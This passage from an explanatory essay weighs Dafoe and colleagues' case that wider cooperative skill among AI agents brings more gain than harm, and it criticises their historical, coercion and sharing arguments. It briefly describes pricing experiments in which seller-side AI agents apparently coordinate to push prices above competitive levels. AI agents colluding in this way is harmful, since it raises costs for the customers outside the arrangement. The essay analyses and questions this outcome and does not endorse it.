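Dafoe and colleagues think the gains will usually outweigh the dangers if the increase in cooperative skill is large and widely shared. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and only sometimes harms outsiders as a side effect. They also expect improvements in coercion to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train harder keep the same chances of winning, while improvements in cooperation add up. Finally, they point to cells forming organisms and tribes giving way to cities and states as signs that large cooperative groups do better than small parasitic ones.

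The historical argument is the weakest, because many states grew by conquest, and a group's success does not show that outsiders gained from it. The argument about coercion works best for threats that only transfer wealth. Dafoe and colleagues reply that deterrence can also restrain destructive threats, as it has with nuclear weapons, but a single failure of deterrence could outweigh many years of success.

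The first argument depends on how widely people share the skill. If all six customers had agents that could jointly refuse to pay more than $2, neither shop would gain by charging $3. But customers are usually more numerous and scattered than sellers, which makes them harder to organise. Most of the pricing experiments gave agents only to the sellers and represented customers by a formula, so they don't test what happens when both sides have the skill. Agrawal and colleagues used AI buyers, and prices stayed near the competitive level until the chief executive's threat pushed them up.
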